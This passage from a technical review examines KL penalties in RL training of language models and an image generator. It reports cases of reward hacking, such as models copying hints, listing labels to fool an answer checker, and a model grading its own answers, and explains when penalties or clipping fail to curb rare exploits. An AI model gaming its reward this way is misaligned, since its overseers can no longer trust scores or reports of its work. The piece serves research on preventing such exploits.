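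If the fine-tuned model copied the hint about as often as its examples did, raising the copying rate from 30% to 97% takes only about 1 nat of KL divergence, so a KL budget would have had to be extremely tight to prevent it. Information about correctness was much more effective. When the researchers audited accepted answers and used the results to adjust each update, 97.2% of answers were correct, and auditing a quarter of them still gave 95.2%.

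### Which recipes keep the penalty

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were KL-regularised to a predictive model. Published recipes for reasoning models no longer fit that description. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two examples from 2025. Hu and colleagues improved reasoning using PPO with rule-based rewards and no KL penalty. Yu and colleagues removed the penalty from the GRPO algorithm, arguing that a model learning to reason at length may need to move far from its starting point.

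Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models, also left the penalty out for tasks with rule-based rewards. *DeepTool* (2026), a recipe for models that reason with tools, includes a KL term in its formula but sets the coefficient to zero. Other developers keep a small penalty, and some reset the reference policy during long runs, as *Scaling Up RL* does.

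*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory's report on a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, lists no KL coefficient for the reinforcement learning of its specialist models, which each cover one domain. It says only that the GRPO settings stay close to those of earlier work. DeepSeek then replaced a final stage of mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from teachers' judgements of its own outputs. This also keeps the model close to a reference, but if the teachers were trained with reinforcement learning, the model may copy their ways of exploiting the reward along with their skills.

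DeepSeek also dropped conventional reward models. For tasks that are hard to check, the model being trained grades responses against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves its grading and its answers together. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust. But the same network writes and grades the answers, so it may miss its own errors, and a rising score is weak evidence that the answers are good.

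These descriptions of what developers did don't show how the same models would have turned out with a different penalty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google generally don't publish such settings for their strongest models, so the public record is mostly about open models.

### A brake or a safeguard

The case against the KL penalty is strongest when a program can check answers reliably. If the checker is never wrong, there is nothing to exploit, and the penalty only slows learning. Suppose a developer wants to guarantee that an exploit the reference policy produces one time in a million appears at most 1% of the time after training. This requires limiting the KL divergence to about 0.08 nats, which lets the success rate on a problem rise from 10% to only about 24%.

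Controlled comparisons confirm that the KL penalty can reduce performance. In *PrAg-PO*, raising the coefficient to 0.04 substantially lowered accuracy in mathematics. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) also found that performance fell as the coefficient rose. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that a KL limit does not correct the proxy's flaws. It calls the penalty a last-resort hedge and favors improving the reward.

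The other side points out that checkable rewards are often less reliable than they look. Moya and colleagues describe work by Helff and colleagues in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. Models trained with an automatic checker often listed the label of each example instead. The checker accepted these lists because it tested only whether the labels were correct. Moya and colleagues also cite evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies exploits a model picked up in earlier fine-tuning. A KL penalty protects least against these exploits.

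Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping the penalty risks reward hacking when the score comes from a reward model or a language-model judge. In their experiments, described earlier, the penalty lowered accuracy when a rule checked the answers but prevented a collapse when a language model graded them.

There is also a theoretical reason to keep a weak penalty. As explained earlier, the optimal policy under any KL penalty keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities for accepted answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that as the penalty goes to zero, this optimum approaches the reference policy restricted to accepted answers. With no penalty, a policy that always uses the same exploit scores as well as any other whose answers are all accepted, so which one training reaches depends on the path it takes.

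A penalty may also preserve skills that the current training doesn't reward. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports one setting in which GRPO scored 74.0 in one domain and 4.1 in another without a penalty, and 61.1 and 34.4 with an ordinary KL penalty. In another setting, the ordinary penalty lowered both scores.

### Stability and strategy collapse

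Some developers use a KL penalty mainly to stop training from breaking down, which can happen even if the reward is accurate. In *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO without a penalty collapsed when rewards were sparse, and its error rose during training. The paper's penalty measured distance from the policy that had just generated the responses, so it kept individual updates small but did not keep the model close to a trusted starting point. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether KL penalties protect against exploits.

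Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, studied collapses late in training, in which accuracy rises for a long time and then drops abruptly. They observed these collapses in two families of models, under three training algorithms without a penalty and under GRPO with either a KL penalty or a related one. They attribute the collapses to the loss of alternative ways of solving problems. They define a strategy as a group of responses that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. They prove that training concentrates probability on a single strategy, under assumptions about step sizes and response lengths.

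Exponential tilting shows why a fixed KL penalty may not stop a policy from concentrating on one strategy. Suppose two strategies are equally likely under the reference policy and earn average rewards of 0.7 and 0.6. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the optimal policy uses the better one 73% of the time. At β = 0.01, the odds favouring the better one are about 22,000 to 1. More generally, a theorem shows that nearly all of the probability goes to one strategy once the gap in reward is large enough relative to β.

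A larger β would keep both strategies in use, so the theorem doesn't show that every KL penalty fails. It would also slow learning, and *PrAg-PO* found this trade-off, with the stronger penalty delaying collapse but lowering accuracy. Huang, Xu and Li instead prompt the model with several solution methods for each problem and add a term that keeps any one of them from dominating. This improved accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points over the baselines.

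### What the code actually penalises

Two recipes with the same KL coefficient can restrain a model very differently. Developers estimate KL from sampled tokens, and *A Comedy of Estimators* compares two common formulas. With P for a token's probability under the current policy and Q for its probability under the reference, they are

K1 = log(P/Q) and K3 = Q/P − 1 − log(Q/P)

K1 and K3 both average to the KL divergence, but their effect on training depends on whether developers put them in the reward or the loss. Subtracting β · K1 from the reward gives the correct gradient on average, and a token whose probability has risen from one in a million to nearly one loses 13.8β of reward. If developers instead put K3 directly into the training loss, as the GRPO formula in *DeepTool* does, the push against that token has a weight of β · (1 − Q/P), which never exceeds β however rare the token was.

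When K3 is used in the loss, its gradient is on average that of the reversed divergence, KL(Q‖P). This divergence mainly penalizes a policy for giving up behavior the reference has, and barely penalizes new behavior. Raising an exploit's probability to 41% increases the reversed divergence by about 0.53 nats, whether the exploit started at one in a million or one in 10^18. A small reversed divergence therefore doesn't guarantee the limit on exploits given at the start of this section.

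In the paper's experiments, K1 in the reward gave the best results on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Training was stable with K3 in the loss, but K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every coefficient. When the model learned from responses that older versions of itself had written, training was unstable without a penalty, but either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss kept it stable.

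Many developers also clip the log-ratio, replacing values beyond a threshold τ with τ, because a few extreme values can make the estimate very noisy. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, show that clipping reduces this noise but introduces a bias that more data does not remove. They balance the two by clipping a smaller share of the log-ratios as the sample grows. At 95% confidence and with eight responses per prompt, their rule clips the most extreme 13% for 1,000 prompts and 1.3% for 100,000.

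This rule makes the measured objective more accurate, but that is a different aim from stopping exploits. If τ is 5, a policy that always uses an exploit incurs a penalty of only 5β, even if the exploit had a probability of one in 10^18 under the reference policy. Protection against very rare exploits depends on the penalty growing with their rarity, and clipping limits that growth.

### Penalising only suspect samples

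If the proxy is right about most outputs, penalising all of them is mostly unnecessary. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) penalise only outputs whose scores look suspicious. They trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on a proxy that measured either how accurately it rendered text or how well it followed prompts about the number, colour and position of objects.

The method ranks the images in each batch by the proxy and by two other reward models. If the proxy places an image above 95% of the batch but the others place it above only 25% on average, its suspicion score is 0.7. The KL penalty applies to the roughly 10% of images with the highest suspicion scores. The method also resets the reference from time to time and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the rest.

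The table shows the proxy scores alongside HPSv3, a separate model of human preferences that played no part in training.

| Method | Text proxy | HPSv3 after text training | Object proxy | HPSv3 after object training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the diversity credit | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
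| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

Without a penalty, the model produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds. A penalty on every image prevented this but slowed learning. He and colleagues got nearly all of the proxy gain with much less damage, though HPSv3 was still below its starting value after object training. Training on text for 1,400 steps instead of 600 raised the proxy to 0.96 and lowered HPSv3 from 9.75 to 9.51.

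The comparison doesn't isolate the selective penalty, because every version of the method also resets the reference. The diversity credit also matters, since HPSv3 scores were lower without it on both tasks. Two of the paper's measures of image quality come from the same models that decide which images to penalise, so HPSv3 is a fairer test.

A counting test gives some support to the view that the penalty holds back learning. He et al. trained models on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked them for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time. Training with a uniform penalty of 0.04 raised this to 9%, compared with 28% for no penalty and 38% for GARDO. But a weaker uniform penalty of 0.01 gave 27%, almost the same as no penalty, so much of the apparent harm came from setting the coefficient too high.

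Selective penalties don't limit exploits in general, because the policy can move any distance from the reference policy on outputs that look safe. Like ensembles, they also miss any error that all the reward models share.
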